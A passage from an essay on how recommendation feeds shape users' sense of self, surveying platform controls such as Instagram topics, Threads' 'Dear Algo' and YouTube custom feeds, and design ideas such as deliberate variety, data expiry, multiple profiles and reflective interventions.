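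The advertising experiments suggest that a visible label can also influence the person who reads it, if the label is plausible. Someone who sees "From Street Style" above her posts every day may come to think of street style as her thing. Instagram lets people show their interests to friends, and Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes an option to highlight three topics for the coming year. This gives people some control over how they appear to others, which is part of what Agre wanted, but it also gives them a reason to live up to the list. On Threads, requests for posts on a topic are public, so a man losing his faith can hardly use them to ask for posts about atheism.

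The predictions still depend on other people's data. Netsafe's *Control your scroll* lists "content enjoyed by others with shared interests to you" among TikTok's signals. In Meta's system, a user can add painting as a topic, but the system chooses among thousands of painting videos based partly on which videos tend to have the same viewers. Farah can remove a topic that her neighbours like, but she can't tell the system to stop comparing her with them.

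Finally, companies decide which controls exist. Engadget notes that Instagram's users can't ask for fewer advertisements. PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt* reports that the custom feed works only for people who keep their watch history on, so they have to let YouTube record their viewing in order to tell it what they want. Videos they watch in the custom feed may then influence their main feed. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* adds that Meta has not disclosed how much weight it gives a "Dear Algo" request relative to other signals. Guo and colleagues say that Instagram's list shows only part of what the system uses. In their tests, the interests the system kept accounted for only 54.4 per cent of the events in people's histories.

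Despite these objections, the tools still help Farah, who knows what she doesn't want. They do much less for the boy whose bookshop showed him only fantasy novels, because he would have to ask for poetry before finding out that he likes it. Brown similarly argues that if Spotify had played only what the journalist Ellie House asked for, she would probably never have come across the "sapphic" playlist that helped to make her think about her sexuality. He suggests that systems should tell people which groups they resemble and ask whether they want more of what those groups like.

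### Designs that keep identity open

Some designers try to leave people room to change without relying on them to ask for it. Delacroix and Veale (2019), in *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self*, argue that explaining profiles to people is not enough. They say a person keeps a sense of self by going back and forth between how the world defines her and what she makes of it. An environment that adapts too smoothly removes the friction this requires. Suppose a smart home detects that a father is about to lose his temper and quietly removes the cause. The evening goes better, but he misses a chance to notice the gap between his anger and the parent he wants to be. Delacroix and Veale suggest that such adaptation could in time amount to "social cruelty", a term the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni uses for attacks on a person's sense of self such as torture and slavery. That seems a great exaggeration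 for a video feed, but the example of the father doesn't depend on it.

**Deliberate variety** can keep a feed from narrowing by itself, but it makes recommendations somewhat less accurate. Suppose a listener clicks on 10 per cent of the songs an app picks for her and 2 per cent of random ones. If the app makes one song in ten random, her clicks fall from 10 to 9.2 per hundred songs. YouTube leaves variety to the user. According to heise online's *YouTube*, one of YouTube's example prompts asks for "something different from what I normally see in my feed". Meta limits how often any one declared interest appears, and in a six-day randomised test a stricter limit cut its measure of flooded feeds by 15.4 per cent. The test shows that companies can reduce repetition, but not that users discover anything new about themselves. Delacroix and Veale add that researchers usually count a surprising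 recommendation as successful if the user likes it, which assumes that she already had the taste and the system only had to find it.

**Forgetting old data** would help the woman who gave up nursing and keeps getting hospital jobs. If a job site halved the weight of each click every three months, 400 clicks on hospital jobs would count for only 25 after a year, and 30 new clicks on carpentry would outweigh them. But the site would also lose interests she still has but rarely acts on, such as a yearly search for summer work. It could lose her corrections too, and repeat the mistake. Meta avoids losing corrections by letting inferred interests expire while keeping the user's own edits until she changes them. But edits can also go out of date, since a user may welcome at thirty a topic she blocked at nineteen. YouTube's custom feeds disappear after 30 days without use, and requests on Threads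 last three days. There seems to be no published test of whether expiry changes how people see themselves.

**Several competing profiles** would keep any one description from becoming the definition of a person, which is also the purpose of agonistic machine learning. Middleware would provide them by letting a user switch between feeds from different providers. Switching takes effort, and she may have to share her data with more companies, though each could predict her less well if it held only part of her history. There is little evidence that several profiles have this effect. One participant in Kondo and colleagues' study compared his YouTube map with his Spotify map and remarked that he had a different personality on each. That fits Koops and Galič's idea that people have several selves, but it is only one person's remark. Reposting someone else's "Dear Algo" request lets a user try that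 person's stated preferences for three days, but not their whole profile.

Delacroix and Veale also compare passive and active interventions. Passive interventions give people a wider view of their habits and let them decide whether to change, which addresses the worry that people don't notice what they have become used to. A browser extension called Balancer showed a stick figure carrying a load that became more lopsided the less politically varied the user's reading was. It had a small effect on what people read. In a 2018 study, some visualizations of users' profiles helped them identify their blind spots. Other systems show a user what people in her network are seeing, which works for public posts but not for private ones. These interventions don't make recommendations less accurate, but they require attention, and people can ignore them as easily as a settings page.

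**Active interventions** are meant to interrupt habits that people have stopped questioning. A system might occasionally surprise users in ways that make them reconsider a routine, or require regular, creative input to keep learning from them. Delacroix and Veale think this need not be paternalistic if the aim is to open up choices rather than push people towards one. But to design a surprise that changes someone's outlook, a company would need to learn how outlooks change, probably by experimenting on its users. Facebook was widely criticised for a similar experiment, in which it altered people's feeds without their informed consent to see whether emotions spread. When Delacroix and Veale wrote, researchers had studied surprise as a way to satisfy users but not yet as a way to make them reflect.

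They place most hope in systems that people can adapt to purposes the designers did not foresee, and would have companies measure success partly by how diversely people use their products. A choir teacher might, for instance, turn a music app into a rehearsal tool that plays the same eight bars forty times. The app would have almost no information about her taste in music, and would look like a failure by the usual measures, such as how well it predicts her next song.
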